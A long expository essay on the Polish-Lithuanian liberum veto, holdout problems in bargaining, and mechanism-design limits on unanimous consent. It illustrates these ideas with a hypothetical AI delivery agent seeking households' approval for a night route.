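Every deputy had the same formal right to object, but in practice its strength depended on who supported him. A sejmik could instruct its deputy to break up the session if the Sejm approved a particular tax or a decision about war. More often, according to Šapoka, a faction of powerful nobles was behind the protest. A deputy without such backing had little chance of holding out. Allies would hurry a protesting deputy out of the hall, because if he stayed he faced persuasion and threats. The majority might then search the city for him and post guards at the gates. Rank also mattered, since deputies from Vilnius sat at the front and got a hearing, while the Sejm could pretend not to hear an objection from Minsk.

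Kings also found the rule useful. John Casimir, who reigned from 1648 to 1668, supported it because it helped him control Sejms that opposed him.

The great families often broke up sessions over private grievances. Kazimierz Pac ended the Sejm of 1701–02 after the king passed him over for a court office. The Czartoryski family led the main reform party and had good reason to dislike the veto, but they broke up a session in 1754 because they feared the session would cancel a division of estates they had profited from. Stanisław Poniatowski, who broke up the Sejm of 1762, became king two years later and tried to reform the state.

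From 1718 foreign governments used the veto systematically. Kosińska describes Russia's methods in *Liberum veto jako narzędzie wpływu obcych mocarstw na sprawy Rzeczypospolitej*. In years when the Sejm met, Russia set aside about 20,000 roubles for bribery, along with furs, jewels and oriental goods as presents. It kept paid agents, encouraged nobles to distrust the king and sometimes hired a deputy to break up the session. Russia and Prussia agreed in a series of treaties, beginning in 1720, to keep the Commonwealth weak and its constitution unchanged. Prussia supplied money and helped hide Russia's part. France joined in from 1729, because a paralysed state improved the French candidate's chances of gaining the throne.

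Jędruch attributes eleven of the disruptions between 1697 and 1763 to Russia, and seven each to Prussia and France. Those figures look more exact than the evidence allows, because around 1730 all three powers wanted every session to fail, and Kosińska describes Russia working through Polish deputies with Prussian money.

The bribes didn't always work. Russia failed to break up the Sejm in 1718, when the king and the nobles stood together, and failed again in 1724 and 1726. Perłakowski attributes the success of the 1724 session to the king's agreement with his military commanders, whose grievances Russia had planned to exploit. In 1726 the Russian and Prussian envoys didn't cooperate. So even a foreign power with money still needed a quarrel inside the country to exploit.

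### Majority sessions as a way around the veto

Polish nobles could legally act without unanimity by forming a confederation, a sworn league that pursued a grievance or responded to an emergency, by arms if necessary. A Sejm that met under a confederation decided by majority vote, so one deputy could not stop it. According to Šapoka, the Sejm always met in this form when the throne was vacant, and it did so at other times during serious unrest or danger from abroad.

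The most productive example was the Silent Sejm of 1717, so called because it allowed hardly any debate. Negotiators for the king and a confederation of rebellious nobles had spent months preparing its laws, and both sides had to approve each proposal. The Sejm then adopted the whole programme at a ceremonial session on 1 February. In effect, an agreement between two organised parties replaced the consent of every deputy. The new laws gave the army a permanent budget and curbed the powers of the military commanders and the sejmiks. Perłakowski considers the session the most important reform of the period and rejects the story, found in many books, that Russian soldiers surrounded the building and dictated the result.

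The king also governed through councils of senators, which decided by majority and dealt with matters from diplomacy to the courts. Perłakowski calls them a kind of substitute Sejm, but they could not replace the Sejm, because it still had to approve their resolutions.

A confederation could also serve the people the veto was supposed to protect the country from. Russia sponsored confederations in 1733, 1767 and 1792. In 1773, Russia, Prussia and Austria wanted the Sejm to approve their seizure of large parts of the Commonwealth. The deputy Tadeusz Rejtan tried to stop his colleagues from forming a confederation for this purpose. Kosińska thinks this may have been the only time anyone used the veto as its defenders imagined, with one honest deputy resisting others who had taken bribes or lost their nerve. Russia, which had posed as the veto's protector, demanded that the Sejm ignore him and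 threatened to abolish the state if it didn't.

### What the paralysis cost

The economic historian Mikołaj Malinowski used rye prices to try to measure what Poland lost when its parliament, the Sejm, stopped working. Merchants buy grain where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive until the price gap between two cities is no larger than the cost of trading between them. A wide gap therefore suggests that trading was costly. The Sejm could lower that cost by setting uniform taxes, standardising measures and restraining illegal tolls.

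Malinowski collected yearly rye prices from 1505 to 1772, converted into silver, for six cities under Polish rule or influence, including Gdańsk, Warsaw and Cracow. For comparison, he collected the same data for four cities in the Holy Roman Empire, whose parliament became more active as the Sejm was failing. He measured the Sejm's activity in two ways, by the number of days it sat in sessions that passed laws and by how many of eight economic areas it made new rules in.

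One part of the study compares how price gaps changed in the two regions after the 1660s. They grew in Poland relative to the Empire. Another part looks at individual years, using a model that in simplified form is:

ln(price gap in year t) = γ × (days in successful session in year t − 1) + other factors

The other factors include war deaths, temperature, wages, interest rates and the general price level. In Malinowski's more careful estimate, which uses only pairs of cities that have no city in common, each extra day of a successful session reduced the next year's price gap by 0.7 per cent. A typical successful session lasted about 50 days, so he puts its effect at about 35 per cent. Compounding the daily effect gives about 30 per cent. New rules in one more economic area reduced the gap by 6 to 9 per cent. The evidence is clearest for uniform taxes and standard measures.

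Malinowski found no link between rye prices and vetoes, which suggests that deputies did not break up more sessions when trade was already bad. If they had, the veto would look more harmful than it was. Malinowski also checked his results using the fact that vetoes were more common late in a king's reign, when a struggle over the succession was approaching.

The study supports the claim that a working parliament helped trade, but it is weaker evidence about the veto itself. The comparison with the Empire combines the Sejm's decline with the improvement of the Empire's parliament, so it can't separate their effects. The paralysis also followed a Cossack uprising and a Swedish invasion, and although Malinowski controls for war deaths, his main measure doesn't show where the fighting took place. The succession struggles that encouraged vetoes might have disrupted trade directly. He warns that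 his figures indicate the scale of the effect but may be too high or too low.

Other economic evidence is less bleak. *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic* (Roháč, 2008) cites research showing that production per person stagnated over the long run but grew steadily between wars. Wages in the main Polish cities, measured in silver, matched or exceeded those in Vienna, Leipzig and Augsburg. City wages are weak evidence about the countryside, where most people lived, but they make it hard to describe the whole period as one of economic collapse.

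Šapoka doubts that abolishing the veto earlier would have saved the state. When a Sejm failed, the sejmiks took the most urgent decisions themselves, and even a successful Sejm could not be sure that the sejmiks would carry out its laws. The veto still seems to have mattered a good deal, since Russia spent money for decades to keep it in use. The country also had powerful neighbours willing to send armies when bribery failed.

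### Religious peace and the case for one person's refusal

Roháč argues that the veto's main effect was to secure religious freedom and peace at home. The Commonwealth was deeply divided by religion, at a time when religious wars and absolute monarchy were spreading elsewhere in Europe. A group that fears persecution has reason to want a veto, because it can then block hostile laws without a majority. Roháč thinks religious questions could justify the rule even after 1652. He does not extend the argument to defence, especially in an emergency, when a veto could leave the country exposed.

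The dates make Roháč's argument harder to assess. The Confederation of Warsaw, the agreement that established religious toleration, dates from 1573, almost eighty years before Siciński's protest. The older custom of seeking consent may therefore explain much of that toleration. However, the Silent Sejm passed laws against religious dissenters at a session where one deputy could not easily stop it, as Roháč's argument would predict. By the 1760s Russia was demanding political rights for dissenters, which most nobles opposed. A veto could not restore the rights dissenters had already lost, though it might once have helped them keep those rights.

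Eighteenth-century defenders of the veto spoke mostly about personal liberty. Grześkowiak-Krwawicz quotes Wojciech Bystrzonowski, who in 1730 compared the power to agree or refuse with the free will that God gives each person. On this view, a deputy owed nobody a reason for his refusal. Seweryn Rzewuski argued in 1790 that every law concerned him too, so he was entitled to a say in it. Defenders also pointed out that a noble with a veto could only prevent things, while an absolute king could do harm. This argument works only if blocking an action is fairly harmless, which was hard to maintain in a country that couldn't raise taxes for its army.

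Critics had attacked the rule from the start. After the broken Sejm of 1652, the poet Wespazjan Kochowski warned against self-interest and abuses, as Lewandowska-Malec (2025) notes. Another poet, Wacław Potocki, called the veto dangerous in the hands of an unworthy citizen. In the 1760s the priest and reformer Stanisław Konarski rejected it completely. Kazimierz Plater later distinguished unanimity, which expresses the will of all, from the veto, which expresses the will of one. The older custom had required people to keep talking with the aim of reaching agreement, but the veto allowed one person to end the discussion.

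*Instytucja liberum veto w perspektywie francusko-polskiej* (Salczyński 2026) compares three other critics' plans to restrict the veto without formally abolishing it. The French philosopher Gabriel Bonnot de Mably said the rule could turn every citizen into a despot. He proposed requiring one thirty-third of the deputies to object together, and he hoped the veto would then fall out of use. Jean-Jacques Rousseau would have kept it for basic constitutional questions. He also suggested trying a lone objector six months after the objection, with death or public honours for life as the only possible verdicts. The Polish diplomat Michał Wielhorski had defended the veto in 1766 but later called it a chain in the hands of the country's enemies. He wanted an objection to stop only the bill it concerned, and only if the sejmiks had not considered that bill beforehand.

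### From deputies to neighbours

Wielhorski's proposal addresses a problem that could easily recur with AI agents. Suppose a company asks the ten households on the example street to approve its agent's plan for the week, and one objects to a delivery at six in the morning. If that objection cancels the whole plan, the household has far more power than it needs to protect its sleep. The company should let people object to each delivery separately, unless the parts of the plan depend on one another. Wicksell's noise barrier is such a case, because households agreed to it only with a particular division of its cost.

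The risk that outsiders will buy a veto also carries over. After compensating every household for the night route, the company would have 25 left. If a competitor secretly offers one household 3 to refuse, and the company can't tell which household has the offer, it has to add 3 to the compensation of all ten. That would cost 30, which is more than the company has left. The competitor can therefore stop a worthwhile route for 3, because one refusal is enough to block it. Households that hold out for more money for themselves raise a related problem, but here the refusal serves somebody who may not live on the street.

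A Polish deputy also faced no legal penalty for objecting and didn't have to explain himself. If residents of a street could refuse a delivery by pressing a button, they would have the same freedom, and nobody could tell a refusal that protects someone's sleep from one that a competitor has paid for. Rousseau's tribunal would have punished frivolous or corrupt objections, but so severely that an honest person would rarely dare to object either. The tribunal would also have moved the real decision from the objector to the judges.

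The confederations show the danger of emergency powers. A developer would probably want an agent to be able to act without everyone's consent in some emergencies, such as to prevent a fire. But if the company can declare the emergency, it can set aside the households' vetoes whenever they become inconvenient, much as Russia did with Rejtan's.

The comparison has limits because the deputies were not the people who stood to lose most from the Sejm's decisions. They represented the nobility, about a tenth of the population. Towns could generally send only observers, and peasants had no say. When the Sejm failed, power passed to local landowners, which Malinowski argues allowed them to raise rents and tighten serfdom. A deputy could sell his veto and leave others to bear the consequences. A household that sells its veto over the night route gives up only its own power to refuse. If the route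 is really harmful, the household gains by stopping it even without a bribe.

A refusal also has much smaller effects on a street. A broken Sejm left a whole country without new laws or taxes, and its people could not turn to another parliament. If one household blocks the night route, the agent can look for a different street or deliver in the morning.

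## Holdouts who block an action to extract payment

A household might also refuse the night route only because it expects the company to pay more for its consent. Economists use the term *holdout* for someone who withholds consent to get a larger payment, although the action could leave them no worse off. Most research on holdouts concerns land assembly, in which a developer has to buy several adjoining plots and any owner can stop the project by refusing to sell. An AI agent that needs everybody's consent and can pay for it is in much the same position as the developer.

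### Why each household prefers to sign last

Suppose each of the ten households would lose exactly 5 from the route, and everyone knows this. The company would gain 75. Nine households have agreed to accept 5 each. The amount the tenth can demand depends on when the company pays the other nine.

If the payments are *contingent*, the company owes them only once all ten households have agreed. Completing the deal then costs 45 plus the tenth household's price, so the company comes out ahead at any price below 30. If the payments are *sunk*, the company has already made them and can't get them back, so the 45 no longer affects its choice. Paying 70 for the last signature would leave it 40 worse off, but walking away would leave it 45 worse off. The tenth household can therefore push the price up to 75.

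The nine early signers gain nothing, because 5 only covers their loss. The tenth could gain 25 if the earlier payments are contingent and 70 if they are sunk. All ten households can work this out in advance, so each would rather let the others sign first. If two wait and insist on 30 each, the total price rises to 100 and the company gives up, even though the route would have produced a net gain of 25 to share.

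The problem can arise even if nobody bluffs or chooses when to bargain. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, model a buyer who approaches the owners one at a time in a fixed order. Everyone knows what the plots and the project are worth, every sale is final, and each bargain splits the remaining gain equally between the buyer and that owner. Applied to a street with only four households, the model gives these prices, working backwards from the last signature:

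| Household | Value to the company of reaching this stage | Price | Household's gain | Left for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 75 | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| Third | 35 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Second | 15 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| First | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The company breaks even with four households, so with a fifth it would never begin. In general, it goes ahead only if

V ≥ nR + (2ⁿ − 1 − n)(R − v)

V is the value of the finished project, n is the number of owners, R is what each owner gives up, and v is what a single plot is worth to the buyer without the rest. In the street example, one household's permission is useless without the others, so v is zero and the condition becomes V ≥ (2ⁿ − 1)R. Each additional household slightly more than doubles the gain the company needs. With ten households and R = 5, the route would have to earn 5,115, although it is worth running if it earns more than 50.

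That number depends heavily on the equal split, and a company that looked ahead would refuse to bargain on those terms. Miceli and Segerson show that the problem disappears if the buyer can cancel earlier purchases when a later one fails, or can buy options (rights to buy later at an agreed price). All the owners then receive the same price. In the street example, each household would get about 7.27, the company would keep about 2.27, and the route would go ahead. The tenth household could demand 30 earlier only because the other nine had already settled for 5 each.

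### Holdouts in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested these predictions by assigning people the roles of buyer and seller and paying them according to the deals they make. In *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009) ran six versions of this kind of game, varying the bargaining procedure, the number of periods and the cost of delay. Sellers often held out, and holding out was profitable on average. But nearly all the deals eventually closed when bargaining could continue for several periods.

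Complete failure is fairly uncommon in other experiments too. DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018), in *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, report that attempts to assemble land failed 9.8 per cent of the time on average across earlier studies, but the rate ranged from zero to 59.4 per cent.

In *Holdout*, Collins and Isaac (2012) tested contingent contracts. One buyer had 12 minutes to buy a unit from each of four sellers, and all of them could exchange messages. Holdouts caused large losses. Contingent contracts made agreement more likely but did not leave buyers significantly better off. Collins and Isaac coded the messages in an online appendix and found that most of the sellers' discussions of a group strategy were about the order of signing, specifically who would sell last. Sellers also colluded more often under contingent contracts, perhaps because they could divide the proceeds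 more equally. So a company that pays only on completion may save the route but keep little of the gain.

The advantage of signing last is less secure than the theory suggests. In *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-Assembly Problem*, Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues had one buyer bargain with two sellers. Under non-contingent contracts, which bound the buyer regardless of the outcome, the first seller earned more wherever the sellers' earnings differed, and most sellers said they preferred to go first. This contradicts Miceli and Segerson's model, at least for very small groups. But non-contingent contracts still increased delay and the risk of failure, so the case for contingent payment doesn't depend on which seller benefits from the bargaining order.

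DeSantis and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Kitchens and Roomets had buyers bargain in turn with four sellers whose values everyone knew. In one version the contracts were contingent, and in the other the buyer could pay a court fee to force a sale. The total gains from trade differed by only 1.5 per cent between the two versions.

Contingent offers can still fail if each owner waits for others to accept. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tried to fix this with a refund bonus, a payment to everyone who agreed to sell if too few others did. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that by the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35 per cent and nearly doubled how often the group reached the required number. On the street, the company could promise every household that signs a payment of 1 if the route falls through, which would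 give households that expect the deal to fail a reason to sign. But one household determined to refuse could still stop the route, and the company would then owe 9 in bonuses.

Land experiments usually require every needed seller to agree, but Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg compared unanimity with majority rule in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*. Groups bargained under one of the two rules, with a cost for each delay. Individuals rejected more offers under unanimity. Unanimity therefore slowed agreement both by requiring more people to accept and by making each person harder to satisfy. Miller and Vanberg take this as support for Buchanan and Tullock's argument about decision-making costs. Tremewan and Vanberg also found more delay under unanimity when they dropped most of the fixed procedure for making offers.

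Some delay can be useful. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (2022) considers groups whose gain from agreeing changes over time. Under majority rule, members may settle for a small gain now because a later coalition could leave them out. Under unanimity, no coalition can leave them out, so they can wait for a larger gain. The paper shows that this can make unanimity the more efficient rule. If the night route will be worth much more in winter, for instance, ten households with vetoes may benefit from waiting.

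### Group size

In the experiments, bargaining got harder as more people took part, but the results differ on how quickly. *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl*, by Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, varied the number of sellers from one to four and found that the buyer earned less as the number rose. In Miller and Vanberg's *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), larger groups rejected proposals more often under both majority rule and unanimity. But the extra delay caused by unanimity was no greater in larger groups, although the researchers had expected it to be. This is some evidence against the very steep rise in the difficulty of reaching agreement that Buchanan and Tullock imagined, though a laboratory group is tiny compared with a city.

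A small group, such as ten households, may also find it easier than a whole city to meet the company's representative in person. *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem* points to experiments on the simpler problem of trade between one buyer and one seller, in which talking face to face let them capture almost all the available gain, possibly because people dislike lying to somebody they can identify. A further experiment, on a simplified holdout problem, suggested that using this dislike can be part of a solution. For large groups, Kominers and Weyl (2010), in *Concordance among Holdouts*, argue that fully respecting the property rights of many sellers eventually eliminates all trade.

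### Oil fields, government bonds and a European veto

Many real oil fields resemble Buchanan and Tullock's example, in which several owners drill into one pool. The owners can usually recover more oil at lower cost if one operator runs the whole field and they share the proceeds, an arrangement called unitization. *Oil Field Unitization* (1985), by Steven Wiggins and Gary Libecap, examines negotiations over seven such agreements. The talks took between four and nine years, and in five of the seven, the final agreement covered less land than the owners had first planned. In the Slaughter field in Texas, the owners formed 28 separate units and spent $156 million on 427 extra wells along the boundaries to stop oil from moving to their neighbours.

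Despite the high stakes, the owners could not agree on what each lease was worth, and therefore on how to divide the proceeds, even though they could agree that joint operation would be profitable. Some knew more about their own wells than the other owners did. State law also seems to have mattered. By 1975, agreements covering whole fields accounted for 38 per cent of oil production in Oklahoma, where a large enough majority could compel the rest to join, but only 20 per cent in Texas, which had no such law. The two states' fields differ in other ways, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gap the law caused.

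Government debt gives a clearer example of people refusing for profit. A government that can't repay its bonds in full may ask the holders to exchange them for new ones worth less. If nearly everyone accepts, the government may be able to afford full payment to the few who refused, so each creditor would like to be one of those few. For a long time, bonds issued under New York law typically required every holder's consent to change the payment terms.

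Argentina defaulted on its debt in 2001, and by 2010 the holders of about 93 per cent of it had accepted an exchange. Investment funds led by NML Capital refused and won a US court order that barred Argentina from paying the creditors who had agreed unless it also paid the funds. With those payments blocked, Argentina defaulted again in 2014. In 2016 it agreed to pay NML and three other funds about 4.65 billion dollars. The amount at stake was large enough to pay for years of litigation.

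Many bonds now contain *collective action clauses*, under which a large majority of creditors, often 75 per cent by value, can bind the others. Mexico's use of one in 2003 helped make them standard in New York. The early clauses counted votes separately for each bond issue, so a fund could still buy enough of one small issue to block changes to it. Holders blocked changes to some of Greece's foreign-law bonds this way in 2012, and Greece kept paying those bonds in full. Clauses introduced from 2014 let a government count votes across all its issues together. How cheaply a fund could acquire a blocking share therefore mattered more than the total number of creditors. An agent's developer would face the same problem if it replaced one veto per household with one per building, because a competitor might then need to win over only the smallest building.

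The payment a holdout extracts can come from outside the project it is blocking. In December 2022, Hungary was blocking two European Union measures that needed unanimous approval: an 18-billion-euro loan package for Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. At the same time, the other governments were deciding how much EU funding to withhold from Hungary over corruption and the rule of law. In a package deal, Hungary dropped both objections, while the others approved its 5.8-billion-euro recovery plan, subject to conditions, and reduced the funding freeze from 7.5 billion to 6.3 billion euros.

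The EU has only 27 members, so having few veto holders doesn't prevent this kind of exchange. The members make many decisions together, so each government has many things it can ask for. Hungary could ask for something worth far more to it than any direct cost of the Ukraine loan. A household that deals with a delivery company only once has fewer things to ask for. But if the company also manages the building, a tenant could refuse the night route until the company repairs the lift.

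### Refusals that reflect a real loss

Hungary's government denied that it was blackmailing anyone and said it opposed joint borrowing on principle, while its critics saw a bargaining tactic. Both could be partly right, and the motive can't be determined from the vote alone. Miceli and Segerson cite the legal scholar Steven Shavell's distinction between "honest holdouts", who want no more than a thing is worth to them, and "strategic holdouts", who want more. Suppose the company offers two households 5 each, and both ask for 12 and would accept it. One would lose 12 because a resident works early shifts, while the other would lose 5 and hopes to make a profit of 7.

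Laboratory researchers can distinguish holdouts from owners who value their property above the offer, because the researchers assign the values themselves. Winn and McCarter (2016), in *Who's Holding Out?*, used this to check who caused deals to fail. A buyer had up to five periods to buy plots from two sellers, and everyone's earnings shrank with each period of delay. Buyers and sellers knew only their own values. Sellers turned down an offer above their own value in 22.6 per cent of cases, but 60 per cent of the buyers' final offers were below the level that would have maximised the buyer's expected profit. Buying both plots would have created a gain in 32 of the 45 negotiations, and the buyer bought both in 23 of these. In four of the nine failures, neither seller had refused a profitable offer.

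An outsider watching those four negotiations might have called the two owners who blocked a worthwhile project holdouts, although the buyer had offered them too little. Observers could easily make the same mistake about neighbours who refuse an AI agent, particularly if the company supplies the estimate of the neighbours' losses.

Mistaking an honest refusal for a strategic one can do serious harm. Winn and McCarter recount the case of New London, Connecticut, where seven families lost their homes after the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory purchase in 2005. The developers never raised the money, and the land was still an empty field in 2014.

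How much of the gain a household should get is also a fair question. At a price of 5, the company keeps all of the 25 surplus. A household that asks for 7 is technically a holdout, but the company would still keep 5 if all ten households asked for that much. Their demands become destructive only when they total more than 75, or when the bargaining costs more than the route is worth.

### When the agent can reroute or wait

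If an agent can't pay for consent, nobody has a financial reason to refuse unless an outsider bribes them. This removes the holdout problem but also rules out compensation, so the company can't make a deal that could have left all ten households better off.

Using another street is often a better remedy. Suppose the company could earn 20 by sending the agent down a different street, after paying everyone there. With contingent payments, the tenth household can then demand at most 10, because at any higher price the company would earn more on the other street. If the company has already paid the other nine households, the limit falls only from 75 to 55. An alternative protects the company much better if it chooses a street before it pays anyone.

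Winn and McCarter tested the effect of giving the buyer a weak alternative, a substitute plot worth 80 per cent as much to the buyer as the original pair. The share of sellers who refused a profitable offer fell from 22.6 to 6.7 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 4.3 per cent when the buyer could force a sale. Participants lost 11.5 per cent of the possible gains with the substitute, 18.1 per cent without it and 18.6 per cent with forced sales. Forced sales led to legal-style contests over the price and some sales that should not have happened. Winn and McCarter also describe an experiment by Cadigan and colleagues in which the buyer needed two plots and could choose among three owners. All 64 groups reached a deal, in fewer than two periods on average.

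The other EU governments had a similar option in 2022. Shortly before the package deal, they had agreed on a way to guarantee the Ukraine loan without Hungary's approval, which reduced what Hungary could expect in return for its vote on the loan. They had no equally quick way to adopt the tax without its vote.

Waiting works less reliably. In Cadigan and colleagues' *Urban Sprawl* experiment, costly delay reduced holdouts but left both buyers and sellers with less money. On the night route, delay may hurt the company more than the households. They sleep undisturbed during the talks and give up only a possible payment, while the company may have food going stale in a warehouse. An agent that loses little by postponing its work is in a stronger position, especially if its offer expires and the households believe it will leave. If nine households have signed contingent contracts at 5 and the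 tenth wants 20, accepting would still earn the company 10, so the threat to leave is believable only if the company can make more than 10 somewhere else.

Delivery agents can often change streets, so a holdout will usually have less power over them than over a developer who needs one particular plot. A household beside the only road to a hospital would have far more power. Rerouting can also move the noise to people who don't know they can object. Their street would then look cheaper to the agent only because nobody there had asked for compensation.

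## Misreported harm and mistaken objections

Holdouts can block a deal even when everyone knows what each household would lose, but usually only the household knows its own loss. The company can measure the noise outside a bedroom window but not how lightly the person inside sleeps. Suppose a household's loss from the night route is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10, and nobody else can check it. The company still gains 7.5 per household, and everyone knows that.

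### Reports that set the payment

The company could ask each of the ten households for its loss, run the route if the reports total no more than 75, and pay every household what it reported. A household that would lose 5 gains nothing by telling the truth, because the payment only covers its loss. If it reports 10 while the others stay truthful, it gains 5 almost every time, because the lie raises the chance that the total exceeds 75 from about 0.1 to just 1 per cent. But the other nine can reason the same way. If all ten report 10, the total is 100 and the company drops a route that was probably worth running.

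*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) describes misreporting as a general obstacle to change. People who would lose exaggerate their losses, and people who would gain understate their gains. Only the fear of stopping the whole project restrains them, and that fear weakens as the group grows and each report matters less. Lehrer and Neeman deliberately exclude the holdout problem, in which people refuse a good offer in the hope of a better one, so the difficulty they find remains even if everyone accepts any deal that leaves them no worse off.

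Whether the households exaggerate or understate their losses depends on who holds the right. Households with a veto can gain by exaggerating. But if the company could run the route without asking, and the households had to pay it to stop, they would understate their losses, as the light sleepers might with Wicksell's noise barrier. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, contrasts these two cases for a town and a polluting factory.

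The company can avoid exaggeration by naming a price and letting people take it or leave it. A household then has no reason to lie, since it does best by accepting any offer that covers its loss. Take a street with one household. An offer of p is accepted with probability p/10, so the company expects to earn

(7.5 − p) × p/10

The company's expected profit is highest when it offers p = 3.75, which the household accepts 37.5 per cent of the time. The route is worthwhile whenever the loss is below 7.5, which happens 75 per cent of the time, so half of the worthwhile deals fail. They fail because the company wants a profit. If it were willing to break even, it could offer 7.5 and lose no worthwhile deals.

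With ten households, all of them must accept. If the company makes the same offer to each and pays only if everyone agrees, it expects to earn

(75 − 10p) × (p/10)¹⁰

The best offer is now about 6.8 per household. All ten households accept it about 2 per cent of the time, although the route is worthwhile in over 99 per cent of cases. Even if the company gave up its profit and offered each household 7.5, all ten would accept only 5.6 per cent of the time.

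If the company offers no payment, people have reason to object even when they expect almost no harm. Suppose a household gets nothing from the route and sees a one in twenty chance that the noise will cost it 10. Its expected loss is only 0.5, but refusing is free, so it refuses and has no reason to check how likely the harm is. If the company offered 2, the household would accept, since refusing would mean giving up 2 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5.

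### Why large groups almost never agree

Two results from around 1990 show that better offers or cleverer bargaining can achieve little in a large group. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, considered a firm that wants to build a polluting plant. The firm seeks profit and compensates the residents, each of whom privately knows their own damage and can veto the plant, according to the summary in Kambhampati (2026), *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement, without assuming that whoever designs the procedure wants a profit. In both models, under fairly general conditions, the chance of approval falls towards zero as the number of people grows.

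The results rest on four assumptions:

- Losses are private and independent. Each household knows only its own loss, which reveals nothing about anyone else's.
- The procedure is a *truthful mechanism*, one in which nobody gains by misreporting their harm or benefit.
- There is *voluntary participation*, which means that nobody ends up worse off than if they had refused.
- There is *budget balance*, which means that the participants cover the payments, with no outside subsidy.

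Assuming that people report their losses truthfully is less restrictive than it looks. If people lie in a predictable way under some procedure, a mediator could collect their true losses, work out the lies they would have told, and apply the same procedure to those lies. The outcome would be the same, and nobody would need to lie. Economists call this the revelation principle. It means that a limit on truthful mechanisms also applies to any kind of haggling, including haggling by AI negotiators on the households' behalf.

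The derivation starts with one household. Let q(x) be the chance that the route goes ahead if the household reports a loss of x, and t(x) the payment it can expect, both averaged over what the others might report. A household that truly loses x then expects to gain

U(x) = t(x) − x·q(x)

It could also pose as a household with a slightly larger loss, x + d. It would receive that household's payment but suffer d less whenever the route ran. To keep it honest, the company must make the truth at least as profitable:

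U(x) ≥ U(x + d) + d·q(x + d)

The same condition links x + d to x + 2d, and so on up to the worst possible loss of 10. A household that loses 10 must not end up worse off, so U(10) is at least zero. Adding up all the small steps gives

U(x) ≥ ∫ₓ¹⁰ q(z) dz

The right-hand side is the reward that a household with loss x must receive, on top of its actual loss, for not exaggerating. In a large group, one report hardly affects the decision. If the route is almost sure to run, q is close to 1 whatever the household reports, and the reward is close to 10 − x. The company then pays each household about x + (10 − x) = 10, so one that sleeps soundly and loses nothing receives about as much as one kept awake all night.

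With smaller groups q varies, but averaging the inequality over all possible losses gives a simple rule. When losses are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the expected reward equals the expected loss, so each household costs the company 2x instead of x. Let G be the company's total gain, and let Q be 1 if the route runs and 0 if it doesn't. Budget balance then requires

E[(G − 2Σxᵢ) × Q] ≥ 0

The route is worthwhile if G is at least Σxᵢ, but funding the payments requires a gain of at least 2Σxᵢ. The average of 2x is 10, so in a large group the doubled losses will almost certainly total close to 10 per household, which a gain of 7.5 per household can't cover. The budget can balance only if the route runs very rarely.

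The result doesn't depend on losses being evenly spread. For another distribution, with density f and cumulative probability F, a household that would lose x costs the company x + F(x)/f(x), which economists call its virtual cost. The second term averages to the gap between the worst possible loss and the mean loss, so the average virtual cost equals the worst possible loss. In large groups, an action therefore almost never passes unless the gain per person is at least about as large as the most that anybody could lose. Even if only one person in a thousand might lose 1,000, that possible loss matters more than the average loss.

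The table applies these formulas to streets of different sizes, always with a gain of 7.5 per household. The last column gives the highest approval rate that any procedure can reach under the four assumptions, if the budget has to balance only on average.

| Households | Route is worthwhile | All accept the best common offer | Highest possible approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 37.5% | 75% |
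| 2 | 87.5% | 25% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 2.2% | 21% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 0.002% |

For ten households, good design can raise the approval rate about tenfold. Under the best procedure, the route runs whenever the losses total less than about 43, whereas a fully informed company would run it for losses up to 75. With a hundred households, no design helps. Everyone on the street would know that the route was worth more than the total losses, but they still couldn't agree to it. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which it is common knowledge that approval is efficient, yet the probability of approval goes to zero as the group grows.

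The table also assumes that everyone knows what the company gains. If the company can hide its gain too, even one household and one company may fail to make a worthwhile deal. Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, trace this result to Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 work on a single buyer and seller.

### How close the gain must come to the worst case

Xi and Xie model n people deciding whether to pay for a public project. If the project's cost grows faster than the square root of n, the chance of approval goes to zero as n grows. For costs that grow more slowly, they construct a truthful mechanism that approves nearly all worthwhile projects in large groups. Its designer needs to know only average valuations.

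In the street example, their cost corresponds to the gap between the company's gain and the total of every household's worst possible loss. With 10,000 households, that total is 100,000 and the square root of n is 100. A company that gained 99,900 could win approval about nine times out of ten. A company that gained 75,000 would practically never win it, even though actual losses would be about 50,000.

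All these calculations use known probabilities, but Kambhampati's model does not. In it, each person places either a high or a low value on a project, and a profit-seeking firm plans cautiously, giving priority to the situations in which it would earn least. The firm may not make anyone worse off, whatever the others turn out to want. Its best procedure again fails in large groups unless nearly everyone values the project highly. Suppose 100 people are deciding, and the project is worthwhile if more than 50 of them value it highly. If 90 do, the chance of approval is at most 1 in 1,024, according to Kambhampati's formula.

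Lehrer and Neeman relax a different assumption, that one household's loss reveals nothing about the next. In their model, people can know a good deal about their neighbours, but each person knows little more than anyone else about the group as a whole. They also require the procedure to ignore people's identities and to treat all large groups similarly. The payments then become fixed sums that don't depend on anyone's actual loss. The budget can't give everyone enough to cover a large loss, so someone in a big group is sure to be left worse off, and that person's veto blocks the change.

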